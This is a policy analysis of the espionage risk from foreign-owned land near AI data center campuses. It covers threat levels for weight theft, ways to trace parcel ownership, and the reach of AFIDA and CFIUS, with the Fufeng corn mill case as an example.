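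Unlike a spy parked on the road, the owner of neighboring land has time, mains electricity and an ordinary reason to be there. RAND describes how the CIA picked up the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Being close worked in that case, but the office was one floor away from the target, and a field half a mile from a data hall is a much worse position for eavesdropping.

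Physical access also differs from owning land nearby. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, a mechanic allegedly plugged in the USB device, and the attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get him inside. None of this depended on owning neighboring land. A repair contractor with a badge is probably more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a farm next to the site, although the farm could be a discreet place to meet the contractor.

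Networks are also rarely isolated completely. One expert told RAND that networks classified as secret or top secret had unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year. If private operators do no better, a patient hacker may still find a way in remotely, which again reduces the advantage of being nearby.

### Where proximity enters the security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five categories by their people, time and money, and matches each to a security level (SL1 to SL5). RAND assigned each defense to a level mainly by judging which attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it stops, so the table roughly shows who would have to be hostile before each kind of physical attack becomes a concern.

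| Level | Size of the attacker's operation | Physical and proximity defenses that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data center |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guards and a log of visitors |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and regular sweeps for unauthorized devices |
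| 4 | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest emanation attacks; no devices near the weights |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Advanced side-channel defenses such as added noise; supervised access for everyone |

Burglary and planted devices are a concern from the lower levels up, while eavesdropping on emanations becomes one only at level 4, where the attacker is a state or something close to it. Level 4 operations are fairly routine for the strongest states, which can run more than 100 a year. But only one of the roughly forty protections RAND adds at that level covers eavesdropping and emanations. Others include employee vetting and hardware limits on output. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 defenses were enough against anyone, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder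 a level 5 operation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat nearness as more important when the target is know-how. They add surveillance from outside the premises as a route of attack. Watching and listening can be enough to steal a training method, whereas stealing model weights takes further steps. Like RAND, they put emanation shielding at levels 4 and 5. However, much of the exposure they describe is in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, so a hostile tenant across from the developer's city office may be a bigger problem than one beside a rural data center campus.

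Thiergart and colleagues address only level 5 and have yet to decide how much shielding the secure areas need. According to public descriptions, the three equipment grades in NATO's emanation standard are based on attackers getting within about 1, 20 and 100 meters. The parcel in the worked example is about 800 meters from the campus fence, eight times the longest of those distances.

AI developers' own commitments are less demanding. RAND noted in 2024 that their published safety policies matched security to a model's risk but hadn't yet set out concrete security plans. In May 2025 Anthropic announced a new security standard that included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. It said the standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, who are the most able to exploit a neighboring parcel.

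### Weighting a neighbor by the other defenses

An assessor can judge how much nearness matters by comparing it with the easiest other route the same attacker could take to the same target. If hundreds of employees can copy the weights and the servers are reachable from the internet, a neighbor adds almost nothing to the risk of theft, and the operator should spend its money on access controls and monitoring. If only a few people can reach the weights and all traffic leaves the building encrypted, the neighbor matters more, mostly as a threat to keys, radio traffic and fiber. The neighbor probably matters most at a site that has isolated its network and limited its output but hasn't shielded its rooms. Shielding the rooms reduces the neighbor's advantage.

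This rule covers theft only, so sabotage needs its own assessment at every site.

If the one-gigawatt campus in the worked example will answer requests from the public, with security around level 2 or 3, the LLC's parcel should be a much lower priority than staff access and stray copies of the weights. The developer should still route fiber away from the parcel and encrypt the guards' radios, because both are cheap, but it can reasonably put off buying the land.

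If the developer instead plans an isolated site for training its most advanced models, the risk from the same parcel justifies substantial spending. Rooms where staff handle keys and offices where engineers discuss their methods should be shielded and on the far side of the campus. RAND mentions that the Soviet Union used laser microphones, which pick up speech from vibrations in objects such as windows, at up to 1,600 feet as early as 1947. The parcel is 2,640 feet from the fence, which is somewhat reassuring, but that record is almost 80 years old. Buying the parcel might cost less than redesigning the buildings, and the case for buying is stronger if the developer finds any sign that a state is behind the LLC. Without state backing, the owners probably lack the people or equipment for anything above level 3, and half a mile of open ground is a fairly good defense against them listening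 in.

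## Finding out who owns the surrounding land

A developer can usually find the recorded owner of every parcel around an AI campus within a few days, because county land records are public. If that owner is a company, finding the person behind it can take months and may fail. Most American companies no longer have to report their owners to the federal government, and many states don't require it either.

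### How far out to look

If a 500-acre campus is roughly circular, the surrounding land within one mile of its boundary covers about 6.3 square miles, or 4,000 acres. At an average of 40 acres per parcel, that is about a hundred parcels to look up. The surrounding land within 100 miles covers about 31,700 square miles, nearly the area of South Carolina, and contains about half a million parcels at the same average.

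The developer should therefore look up every parcel within about a mile of the campus, because most of what a neighbor could film or overhear requires being that close. Beyond that, the developer should start with the land along the fiber routes, since a strip 100 feet wide on each side of a five-mile duct is only about 120 acres. For everything else, searching lists of known foreign holdings takes less work than going through parcels. The 100-mile figure comes from the federal rules on purchases near certain military bases, and those distances are measured from the base, not the campus.

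### Deeds and tax rolls

The county assessor's roll is the best place to start because it lists land parcel by parcel. It gives the name and mailing address of whoever receives the tax bill, the acreage and usually the land's use. The recorder's office holds the deeds, which also show the seller and the date of sale.

Assessors often update ownership only once a year, so their records can miss a recent sale. Buyers normally record their deeds to protect themselves, but an unrecorded sale can still be valid between the parties. Some buyers pay in installments under a contract that leaves the title with the seller until the last payment, so they can occupy the land for years while the seller's name stays on the deed.

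Neither record gives the owner's nationality. Searching for Chinese surnames is a poor substitute, since it would flag Chinese American families who have lived there for generations and miss Chinese-owned companies with generic English names.

### From a company to its owner

When the owner is an LLC, the next step is to check the business registry of the state where it was formed. The entry gives the formation date and a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Some states also list managers or members, but Delaware and Wyoming, two popular places to form an LLC, don't require LLCs to name their members. A shared agent's address reveals little, because one agent may serve thousands of companies. Mortgage and building permit records can be more useful. If the LLC borrowed money for the purchase, the recorded mortgage shows who signed for it, and a building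 permit application lists a contact person. Neither record will exist if the buyer paid cash and hasn't built anything.

Congress tried to fill this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026, according to the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The law firm Troutman explains that only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report. These companies report only their foreign owners. FinCEN also plans to delete the information US persons already submitted.

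Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would cut red tape "without compromising our national security". That is hard to accept for land purchases, since a foreign buyer can avoid reporting by forming a US company for a few hundred dollars. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, to restore the reporting requirement and stop FinCEN from deleting data. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), a statement from the state leading the suit, puts the share of businesses that are exempt at 99.9 percent. The exemption remains in force, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

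A complete database wouldn't have helped the developer directly, because FinCEN never opened it to the public. The exemption mainly hurts the investigators the developer might ask for help.

### What the farmland law requires

The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 (AFIDA) still requires foreign persons who acquire or transfer an interest in US agricultural land to report the transaction to the Department of Agriculture (USDA) within 90 days. Foreign persons include foreign governments, most individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and companies formed or based abroad.

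A US company also counts as foreign if foreigners hold a large enough stake. According to USDA's proposal for new reporting rules (Federal Register, 2026), the current threshold is 10 percent for a single foreign holder or several acting together, and 50 percent for unrelated foreign holders.

AFIDA covers only land used for farming, ranching or timber within the past five years, so its data would omit a foreign-owned warehouse, motel or gravel yard beside the campus fence, as well as a field that nobody has farmed for six years. It also exempts holdings of up to ten acres that earn no more than $1,000 a year from farm products.

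The system also depends on buyers to report their purchases. A late report costs 0.1 percent of the value of the holder's interest per week, so a late filer would take almost five years to reach the maximum penalty of 25 percent. A false report can also cost up to 25 percent. *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period*, a December 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, includes data center companies among the late filers. A developer with foreign shareholders should therefore check its own filings before its neighbors'.

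In 2023 USDA compared AFIDA reports with its farm program records and identified 655 foreign landowners who had probably failed to file. The results appear in updates to *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nine landowners owed penalties, 44 no longer had to file, and 35 had already filed. The updates don't cover what happened with most of the others. The comparison could find only landowners who had dealt with USDA's farm programs, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted land for spying would have no reason to apply to one.

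### How much land, and how good the numbers are

Foreign investors held an interest in about 47.2 million acres of US agricultural land at the end of 2024, or 3.6 percent of all privately held agricultural land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment in U.S Agricultural Land* (2026). USDA gave the total as 46 million acres when it released the data. The difference is probably non-agricultural land, which made up 2 percent of the reported acreage according to *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Agricultural Land Through December 31, 2024* (Estep, Barnes and colleagues, 2026).

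Chinese investors held about 245,000 acres at the end of 2024, according to *AFBF*, an analysis in The Farmer's Exchange by two American Farm Bureau Federation economists. That is about half of one percent of all foreign-held acreage and 0.02 percent of private farmland. Canadian investors held 16.1 million acres. If Chinese holdings were spread evenly over the country's farmland, they would cover less than one acre of the one-mile ring around the campus. A reported Chinese holding that close would be unusual, but the national figure can't show whether a particular parcel is Chinese-held.

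The Chinese total has fallen by about 136,000 acres since its peak in 2021, but part of that decline may be corrected errors. GAO found that USDA's data through 2021 counted the largest Chinese-linked holding twice. By December 2024, USDA had also removed 116 outdated records, covering 21,029 acres, from the holdings it linked to China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The Chandler housing subdivision, whose recorded Chinese ties date from 1983, looks like another outdated record. An assessor who finds a nearby parcel in the AFIDA data should therefore check it against the current deed. USDA's *Detailed Data Underlying the AFIDA Annual Reports* explains that the department generally corrects mistakes only in the following year's release.

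GAO also found that USDA didn't share timely AFIDA data with the agencies that make up CFIUS. Defense Department officials said they needed more specific and current information, and needed it more than once a year. In May 2025 USDA agreed to give the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, the reports filed by investors from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. As of July 2026 USDA had no such agreement with the Defense Department, whose bases prompted much of the concern.

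### Reforms under way

USDA announced a farm security plan in July 2025 and opened an online filing portal in January 2026 to replace paper forms. In April 2026 it began moving responsibility for AFIDA from its farm service to its own Office of Homeland Security. It proposed the new rules in June.

Under the proposal, a late filer from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran would pay 2.5 percent of the value of its interest per week, reaching the maximum in ten weeks. Filers would have to draw the land on a digital map, submit an ownership diagram and name any foreign person who can decide what happens to the land, however many companies are in between. Commenters asked USDA to make filers disclose whether their land is near a sensitive site. USDA left that out but invited further comment. The rule isn't final, and USDA reopened the comment period from November 27 to December 11, 2026.

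The farm bill that the House passed on April 30, 2026, would give USDA a central database of foreign-owned farmland and a chief of operations for AFIDA investigations. USDA's reports would also have to cover the use of farmland for industrial espionage. The law firm Reed Smith describes a new process for USDA to refer suspicious purchases to CFIUS, which would apply only when intelligence supports the suspicion, the buyer comes from one of the same four countries and the purchase requires an AFIDA report. The bill may not pass the Senate. ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Expansion Bill Targets Foreign Adversary Purchases of US Agricultural Land* also notes that the bill builds on the existing AFIDA framework, so the new database would probably still leave out the warehouse and the motel.

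### Tracing the LLC

The developer in the worked example knows that Chinese nationals own the LLC that holds the parcel half a mile away, but it might never have learned this from public records alone. If the owners formed the LLC in Delaware, the deed and tax roll would show its name, its mailing address and the date of the sale, and Delaware's registry would add only its formation date and registered agent.

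The ownership trail ends there. The LLC doesn't have to report its owners to FinCEN because it is a US company. The British Virgin Islands company would have to report only if it had registered to do business in a state, which a foreign company normally doesn't need to do just to own an LLC.

If someone has farmed the parcel within the past five years, AFIDA requires the LLC to file a report that names the British Virgin Islands company. The report doesn't have to name the people behind that company, though USDA can demand their names. The act opens individual reports to public inspection in Washington within ten days of receipt, so the developer can ask to see this one. The annual data would take much longer. USDA published its figures for the end of 2024 in January 2026, and on that schedule a purchase made in late 2026 would show up in early 2028. A missing report may also mean that the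 LLC, which has only just bought the land, is still within its 90 days to file.

If the parcel is scrubland, nobody has to file anything. The British Virgin Islands registry will supply the names of the company's current directors for a fee, but these may be employees of a local firm that runs companies for clients. The list of owners isn't open to the general public. The developer can write to the LLC and ask what it plans to build, but silence would prove little, since many private owners ignore such letters. The FBI has a better chance of identifying the owners because American authorities can request ownership information from the islands. It would still have to find out whether the owners are acting for the Chinese state.

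### Tenants, easements and minerals

The person using a parcel is often not its owner. Short leases rarely appear in county records, and AFIDA exempts leases of less than ten years, which excludes most farm leases because they tend to run year to year. *Characterizing Foreign Investment in U.S. Agricultural Land, 2022* (Miller, Winters-Michaud and Isa) reports that leases of ten years or more made up 32.5 percent of foreign-held farmland in 2022. USDA's proposal would require reports on leases of a year or more, and of any length if the holder is from one of the four countries. For now, the developer has to find tenants by driving around the ring, checking business licenses and building permits, and asking landowners. The Federal Communications Commission's public databases of radio licenses and antenna towers can also show who transmits from nearby.

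An easement gives its holder the right to use someone else's land for something like a pipeline, a power line or an access road. It can matter more than ownership when it lets a company dig next to the campus's fiber duct. Easements are usually in the deed records, but the document may be decades old, so the developer needs a full title search for parcels along the duct. AFIDA exempts easements for purposes other than farming, but USDA has proposed ending this exemption.

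In many states, one person can own the surface of a parcel and another the minerals beneath it. The mineral owner can generally use as much of the surface as is reasonably necessary to reach the minerals, which could put a drilling crew on land whose surface owner is trustworthy. AFIDA's current rules exempt interests that are solely in minerals from reporting. The developer should check its own 500 acres first, because an earlier owner may have sold the mineral rights separately.

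### Watching for new sales

The search has to continue after construction starts, since any neighbor can sell. A monthly check of the recorder's index for the hundred or so parcels in the one-mile ring costs little. It will miss sales in which a buyer acquires the company that owns the land, because the company stays on the deed and no new deed is recorded. AFIDA requires a report if the sale makes the company a foreign person, but only for farmland, and the new owner may not comply.

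The developer can get earlier notice of a sale by paying neighbors for a right of first refusal, which obliges them to offer the developer the land on the same terms before selling to someone else. If a company owns the parcel, the contract should also cover a sale of the company.

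## Whether federal review reaches a purchase near the site

The federal review committee, CFIUS, can examine a foreign purchase of bare land only if the land is in a major port or near a listed installation, meaning a military or other government site named in its rules. A private AI campus isn't a listed installation, however valuable its models. A Chinese company could therefore buy bare land next to one, and CFIUS would have no power to stop it unless a listed installation was also nearby.

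The Treasury Department's *31 CFR Part 802* implements a power that Congress gave CFIUS in 2018. CFIUS can use that power only if the buyer is foreign, the buyer gets substantial rights in the land, the rules cover the land's location and no exception applies.

### The buyer and its rights

A foreign person under these rules is a foreign government, a foreign company, any individual who isn't a US national, or any company that one of them controls. The LLC in the worked example counts as foreign even if its owners formed it in Delaware, because Chinese nationals control it through the British Virgin Islands company. Control counts even if the owners have never used it. Green card holders are foreign persons under these rules, though not under AFIDA, the farmland reporting law, and naturalized citizens are not foreign persons.

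The buyer must also get at least three of four rights: to enter the land, to keep others off it, to develop it and to attach fixed structures to it. An outright purchase normally brings all four. A lease can also qualify, and the rules set no minimum length. In one of the rules' examples, permission to use a neighbor's private road does not count as a lease, while an exclusive right to occupy part of the neighbor's land and attach fixtures to it does. A company that rented a corner of a field for a radio mast could meet this test. A company with only an easement to lay pipe beside the campus's fiber duct probably wouldn't, even though it would have more reason to dig near the duct.

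### Where the land has to be

Appendix A of the rules lists the installations in four parts, and how far CFIUS's reach extends from an installation depends on which part lists it. CFIUS measures that distance from the installation's boundary, not from the town named in the list.

| Base's place in Appendix A | What that part lists | Land CFIUS can review | Parcel 12 miles from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
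| Part 1 | Bases, depots, laboratories, radar sites | Within 1 mile | Out of reach |
| Part 2 | Training centers, test sites and ranges, including some air bases | Within 100 miles | Within reach |
| Part 3 | Active ballistic missile fields | Named counties or other areas | Within reach only in a named area |
| Part 4 | Navy offshore ranges | Parts of the ranges inside US territorial waters | Out of reach |
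| Not listed | – | None | Out of reach |

The original list took effect in February 2020, and the Treasury has expanded it twice. In 2023 it added eight bases to Part 2. *Treasury Proposes Expanding CFIUS Jurisdiction over Land Deals Near Military Installations*, by the law firm Wiley, names them. They include Grand Forks in North Dakota, where CFIUS had concluded that it couldn't review a Chinese company's purchase of land for a corn mill, and Laughlin in Texas, near the wind farm that had alarmed state politicians.

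In the much larger 2024 expansion, the Treasury added 59 installations, 40 to Part 1 and 19 to Part 2, according to its *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations*. It also moved eight from Part 1 to Part 2 and removed three from the list. The National Law Review estimated that the additions could extend CFIUS's reach by more than 600,000 square miles, about a sixth of the country. As of September 2026, the rules listed no later amendment.

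The expansions apply only to new deals. During the 2024 rulemaking, several people objected to a battery factory planned near Camp Grayling in Michigan, a site the Treasury was adding to Part 2, and one asked the Treasury to apply the new list retroactively. The Treasury refused, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The list that applies to a deal is the one in force when the parties sign a binding agreement or complete the deal, whichever comes first. If the Treasury adds the base in the worked example next year, federal review still won't cover the LLC's purchase of the parcel, because the LLC has already bought it.

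### Exceptions

Most urban land is exempt from CFIUS review. Even in a city within 100 miles of a Part 2 installation, CFIUS can review a land purchase only if the land is within one mile of a Part 1 or Part 2 installation or in a covered port, according to the Treasury Department's *Are all real estate transactions in urbanized areas excluded from the regulations?*. In an example from the rules, CFIUS can review a purchase of land 40 miles from a Part 2 installation if the land is rural, but not if it is in an area of 125,000 people. Even a town of a few thousand can count as urban. The exemption makes little difference to most gigawatt campuses, which need a lot of open land, but it can prevent review of land purchases next to a suburban data center.

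The rules exempt a single home from CFIUS review, along with the amount of land that usually comes with a house in that area. In one of the rules' examples, a foreign buyer acquires a house on one acre, half a mile from a listed base, and CFIUS can't review the purchase. A year later the buyer adds five acres of undeveloped land next door, and CFIUS can review that second purchase. A house beside an AI campus would be a good place for a long-term camera, so the exemption covers some of the parcels an assessor should care about. The rules also exempt a tenant who takes no more than a tenth of a building's commercial space and makes up no more than a tenth of its tenants.

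Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can also qualify for an exemption, under strict conditions. For example, at least three quarters of a company's directors must be Americans or nationals of those countries, and a Chinese shareholder with 10 percent of the votes would disqualify it. The British Virgin Islands company in the worked example wouldn't qualify, because Chinese nationals own it.

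### Why the campus itself doesn't count

In the worked example, CFIUS's power over the parcel depends on how the government has classified a base 12 miles away, not on what the campus does or how sensitive it is. If the base is in Part 1, the parcel is 11 miles outside the one-mile limit. If it is in Part 2, CFIUS can review the purchase, provided the parcel isn't in an urban area or just a house with its yard. If it isn't listed, CFIUS can't review the purchase on account of the base.

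The developer should check every listed installation within 100 miles, because a Part 2 test range 80 miles away would put the parcel in the area CFIUS can review even if the nearest base is unlisted. CFIUS's online map tool can help, but the Treasury provides it for reference only.

If a base gives CFIUS the power to review the purchase, the committee can probably consider the campus as well. The rules require it to assess the buyer's intent and capability, the vulnerability that comes with the land, and the consequences for national security. They don't limit those consequences to the base.

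The Treasury couldn't solve the problem by adding private campuses to Appendix A, because the law covers only ports, military installations and "another facility or property of the U.S. Government" that is sensitive. Congress would have to change the law.

CFIUS can separately review foreign purchases of existing American businesses, and the distance limits don't apply to those reviews, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020). In the rules' example, buying an empty warehouse is a real estate deal, but buying it with its staff, equipment and customer list is a business deal. If the LLC had bought a working gravel yard half a mile from the campus, CFIUS could review the purchase wherever the nearest base was. An empty field gets less scrutiny, although its owner can build whatever local rules allow.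 CFIUS can review the building of a new business on empty land, called greenfield investment, only if the land itself is within its reach.

### A factory near Wright-Patterson

A current case in Ohio tests these limits. SolarSpace, a Chinese solar cell maker, intends to lease or buy a facility in Kettering, about 13 miles from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, according to IANS's *Chinese firm near US air base draws scrutiny* (2026). Senator Bernie Moreno called for an investigation of the deal on July 31, asking the Treasury for a comprehensive CFIUS review.

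The real estate rules probably don't allow CFIUS to review the purchase, because the facility is far more than a mile from the base. Even if the base were in Part 2, the urban exemption would apply because Kettering is a built-up suburb of Dayton. CFIUS could still review the deal if SolarSpace took over a working business along with the building, or if the parties had structured the deal to evade review.

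In the parts of the letter that IANS quotes, Moreno cites the importance of the base and Beijing's use of American companies to advance its military and intelligence aims, but he doesn't describe anything that someone could collect from a factory 13 miles away. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, so the public may never learn whether a review took place unless it leads to a presidential decision, which has to be public.

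### Deals that nobody reports

Filing a real estate deal with CFIUS is voluntary, so the LLC breaks no rule by not filing. Few buyers file. In 2025, real estate accounted for seven of the 207 full notices that CFIUS reviewed and seven of the 140 declarations, which are shorter filings. The year before, it accounted for three of 209 notices, according to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm.

A non-notified transaction is a deal that CFIUS could review but that the parties close without filing. CFIUS looks for these in public tips, press reports, classified reporting and commercial databases. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In 2024 it investigated 98 and requested 12 filings. Pillsbury attributes the drop mainly to limited staff during lapses in government funding. The figures combine land and company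 deals, and most of the cases were probably company deals. CFIUS is therefore unlikely to notice an unpublicized farmland purchase unless someone reports it. The developer can report one through the tip line, even after the sale, because CFIUS can review a non-notified deal at any time.

A review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can take another 45. CFIUS can then clear the deal, clear it with binding conditions under a mitigation agreement, or refer it to the president. The president can block a purchase or force a sale if there is credible evidence that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone has spied. In 2024 President Biden used this power against the owners of the Wyoming cryptocurrency mine, in what Pillsbury calls the first divestment order for real estate.

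The leading court case on the buyer's side is about wind farms. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that held the land rights and permits for wind projects in Oregon. The sites were in and around airspace that the Navy used for bombing practice. Ralls notified CFIUS only after closing the deal. CFIUS ordered it to stop building, and on September 28, 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell the companies within 90 days, the first time since 1990 that a president had blocked a foreign deal.

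Ralls sued, and in July 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* that the government had taken its property without due process. The court couldn't review the president's national security judgment, but it held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it, even though the company had closed the deal without asking for approval. The parties settled in 2015, so no court examined whether the wind farms posed a real risk.

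The LLC's owners would have the same rights if the government tried to make them sell. If a developer sends CFIUS a report about its neighbor, the neighbor may learn some of the report's unclassified contents.

### Proposals to widen the law

In his America First Investment Policy of February 21, 2025, President Trump promised to protect land near sensitive facilities and to seek stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield investment. Strengthening that authority depends on Congress, because current law doesn't allow CFIUS to review the purchase of an empty field far from any port or sensitive government site.

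Section 804 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would add facilities that intelligence agencies own or operate to the sites named in the CFIUS law. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 20. The change is narrow because the Treasury can already list sensitive government property, so section 804 would mostly make an existing power explicit. It would help an AI developer only if an intelligence agency had a facility near the campus or perhaps ran one on it. Congress passed the previous year's intelligence bill as part of the annual defense act, so section 804 could also become law through the fiscal 2027 defense act.

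Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, introduced a bipartisan bill on May 7, 2026, that would go much further, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces Bill to Stop China From Acquiring U.S. Farmland* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting U.S. Farmland and Sensitive Sites From Foreign Adversaries Act* (2026) would let CFIUS review purchases and leases anywhere in the country if the buyer is tied to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It would keep exceptions, such as the one for single homes.

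The bill would also require the parties to report a new category of elevated-risk deals to CFIUS. The category would include purchases by such buyers close to a "sensitive site", and a data center would count as one if it met any one of five conditions. A private training campus would meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition in the bill | Would a private training campus meet it? |
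|---|---|
| Part of a core network serving a significant portion of US telecommunications | Unlikely, because it is a customer of such networks |
| Close to another sensitive site | Quite possibly, because airports and some power plants count |
| A landing station for undersea cables | No, unless it is on the coast and doubles as one |
| Processes or stores a large volume of sensitive information or other data critical to national or economic security | Arguably, because it holds model weights |
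| Critical communications infrastructure, as determined by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Only if the chairman decides so |

The fourth condition fits best, since model weights are plausibly critical to economic security, but the bill doesn't mention them and CFIUS might interpret the condition differently. It also applies to a facility that "is used" for such data, so it wouldn't cover a campus still under construction. The second condition may be easier to prove. A gigawatt campus often has a power plant next door, and the plant would count if the secretary of homeland security designated it. CFIUS currently defines "close proximity" as one mile, so the base 12 miles away probably wouldn't be close enough. The secretaries of defense and homeland security could also designate a campus directly, even if it met none of the five conditions.

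For elevated-risk deals, the bill would reverse the burden of proof. Today CFIUS needs credible evidence of a risk before it can impose conditions or refer a deal to the president. Under the bill, CFIUS would have to presume that the risk exists and that no conditions could resolve it. CFIUS could depart from that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, and it would have to explain its reasons to six congressional committees. The president would still make the final decision on whether to block a deal.

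Supporters, including Adam Savit of the America First Policy Institute, want the government to stop such purchases in advance rather than negotiate conditions afterward. In 2024 the Treasury rejected calls for a blanket ban on foreign purchases, saying it would be inconsistent with CFIUS's authority and with the country's open investment policy. The bill is narrower, but an innocent buyer would find its presumption hard to overcome, because it is difficult to prove that one doesn't intend to spy. The case for the bill is strongest where the owners are hidden and the land has a useful view, and weakest for an ordinary family farm with a Chinese owner.

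In the worked example, the parcel's past use could matter more than its proximity to the campus. The bill treats the purchase of any farmland that AFIDA covers as elevated risk when the buyer is tied to one of the six countries. If someone had farmed the parcel recently, a purchase like the LLC's would fall into that category even with no data center nearby.

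## The Fufeng and MineOne cases

Fufeng's planned corn mill in North Dakota and MineOne's cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming, both Chinese-owned, were public tests of the distance rules. CFIUS couldn't review Fufeng's land purchase, while President Biden ordered MineOne to leave its site. That site was beside a Microsoft data center, which makes the case the closest American precedent for the parcel in the worked example.

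### A corn mill in Grand Forks

Fufeng Group, headquartered in Jinan, China, announced in November 2021 that it had chosen Grand Forks, North Dakota, for its first American factory. The $700 million mill would extract lysine and threonine, two animal feed ingredients, from corn (Friedman, O'Brien and Hubner, 2023, *CFIUS Says Chinese Investment in North Dakota Agricultural Land Is Outside Its Jurisdiction*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight).

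Three landowners sold the company about 370 acres. The Land Report's *Chinese Buy North Dakota Farmland Near Air Force Base* (2022) reports that one of them, Gary Bridgeford, received $2.6 million for his land, while The National Law Review's *Not a Covered CFIUS Transaction* gives the same figure for the whole site. Bridgeford thought the base was too far away to matter.

Grand Forks Air Force Base is home to a wing that flies the Global Hawk, a large unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. The base also has a new space networking center central to US military communications worldwide, according to another law firm's alert, Mayer Brown's *CFIUS Determines It Has No Jurisdiction* (2023). The Air Force learned of the mill only from the public announcement. Until then, local economic development meetings had apparently called it only "Project Peony", according to Hauptman (2023), *The Air Force claims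 a proposed Chinese-owned corn plant*. An operator that follows only its local development agency's published agendas could miss a neighbor in the same way.

The City Council gave the mill its first approval in February 2022, and opposition grew over the following months. An Air Force officer at the base warned in a report that China might use Fufeng for covert surveillance. In May a commission that advises Congress on China cited the purchase as a risk. On July 14 three senators asked for a CFIUS review, according to Sen. John Hoeven's *Hoeven, Cramer, Rubio Request CFIUS Review Into Fufeng Land Purchase* (2022). North Dakota's governor, Doug Burgum, soon made the same request.

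### The finding of no jurisdiction

In response, Fufeng itself submitted the deal to CFIUS. By September the committee was reviewing the project and the city had paused its planning work. In October the company filed a full notice under Part 800 of the CFIUS rules, which covers foreign purchases of American businesses, rather than Part 802, which covers real estate.

On December 13, 2022, Fufeng announced that CFIUS had found the purchase to be outside its jurisdiction. The company's lawyers released the committee's letter, which is unusual, but it gave no reasons. The usual explanation, from outside lawyers, is that Part 800 didn't apply because bare land isn't a business. Part 802 didn't apply either, because neither the Grand Forks base nor the Cavalier Space Force Station, the other military site that worried officials, was on the Treasury's list. Fufeng's choice of form therefore probably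 made no difference to the result.

CFIUS kept the right to reopen its review if Fufeng had omitted or falsified important information. The review was otherwise over, but the two sides in Grand Forks interpreted the result differently. Fufeng said it was pleased and looked forward to building, and city officials restarted their planning, according to Clayton's *Federal Committee Says Chinese Company Fufeng Can Move Ahead*. Jodi Carlson, a local opponent, told a television station, "It's not approval, it's not a green light".

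Carlson was right about the law. A finding of no jurisdiction doesn't establish whether a purchase is safe. But officials reviewed the project for about three months, and the Defense Department was among the agencies leading the second phase. Senator Kevin Cramer, who complained about how long the review took, asked for a classified briefing on what officials had learned, and the public has no way to know whether they found anything.

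### The Air Force letter

Six weeks later, in a letter dated January 27, 2023, Air Force Assistant Secretary Andrew Hunter wrote that the mill presented "a significant threat to national security" with near-term and long-term risks to operations in the area. The state's two senators published the letter on January 31, according to Sen. John Hoeven's *Hoeven, Cramer* (2023).

Hunter offered no evidence that Fufeng was a threat and no detail about the risks, as Federal Times' *Air Force opposes Chinese company's corn plant for North Dakota* pointed out at the time. The company's chief operating officer, Eric Chutorash, repeatedly denied that anyone would use the mill for spying.

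Line-of-sight calculations give the Air Force's worry a little support. At 12 miles, a 10-meter antenna would be just out of range of the base's ground radios, but one on top of a 50-meter stack or silo at the mill could have a line of sight to them. A factory would also provide electricity, round-the-clock staff and an ordinary reason for unusual equipment on the roof. But a grain elevator of the same height anywhere within 12 miles would work equally well, and an eavesdropper could pick up the high-flying Global Hawks from hundreds of kilometers away.

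Hunter may have had better reasons that he couldn't publish. His letter shows that the Air Force judged the project a threat, but a reader without a security clearance can't check that judgment.

### How the city stopped the mill

The letter persuaded the local authorities. "We finally have that clarity," Burgum said in a statement from the North Dakota Governor's Office supporting the city's decision to withdraw. Mayor Brandon Bochenski said the federal government had asked for the city's help, and that the city's only remedies were to refuse to connect the site to industrial infrastructure and to deny building permits. In February 2023 the council voted to cancel, as the development agreement and its amendments allowed, according to the City of Grand Forks' project page, *Fufeng USA Development*.

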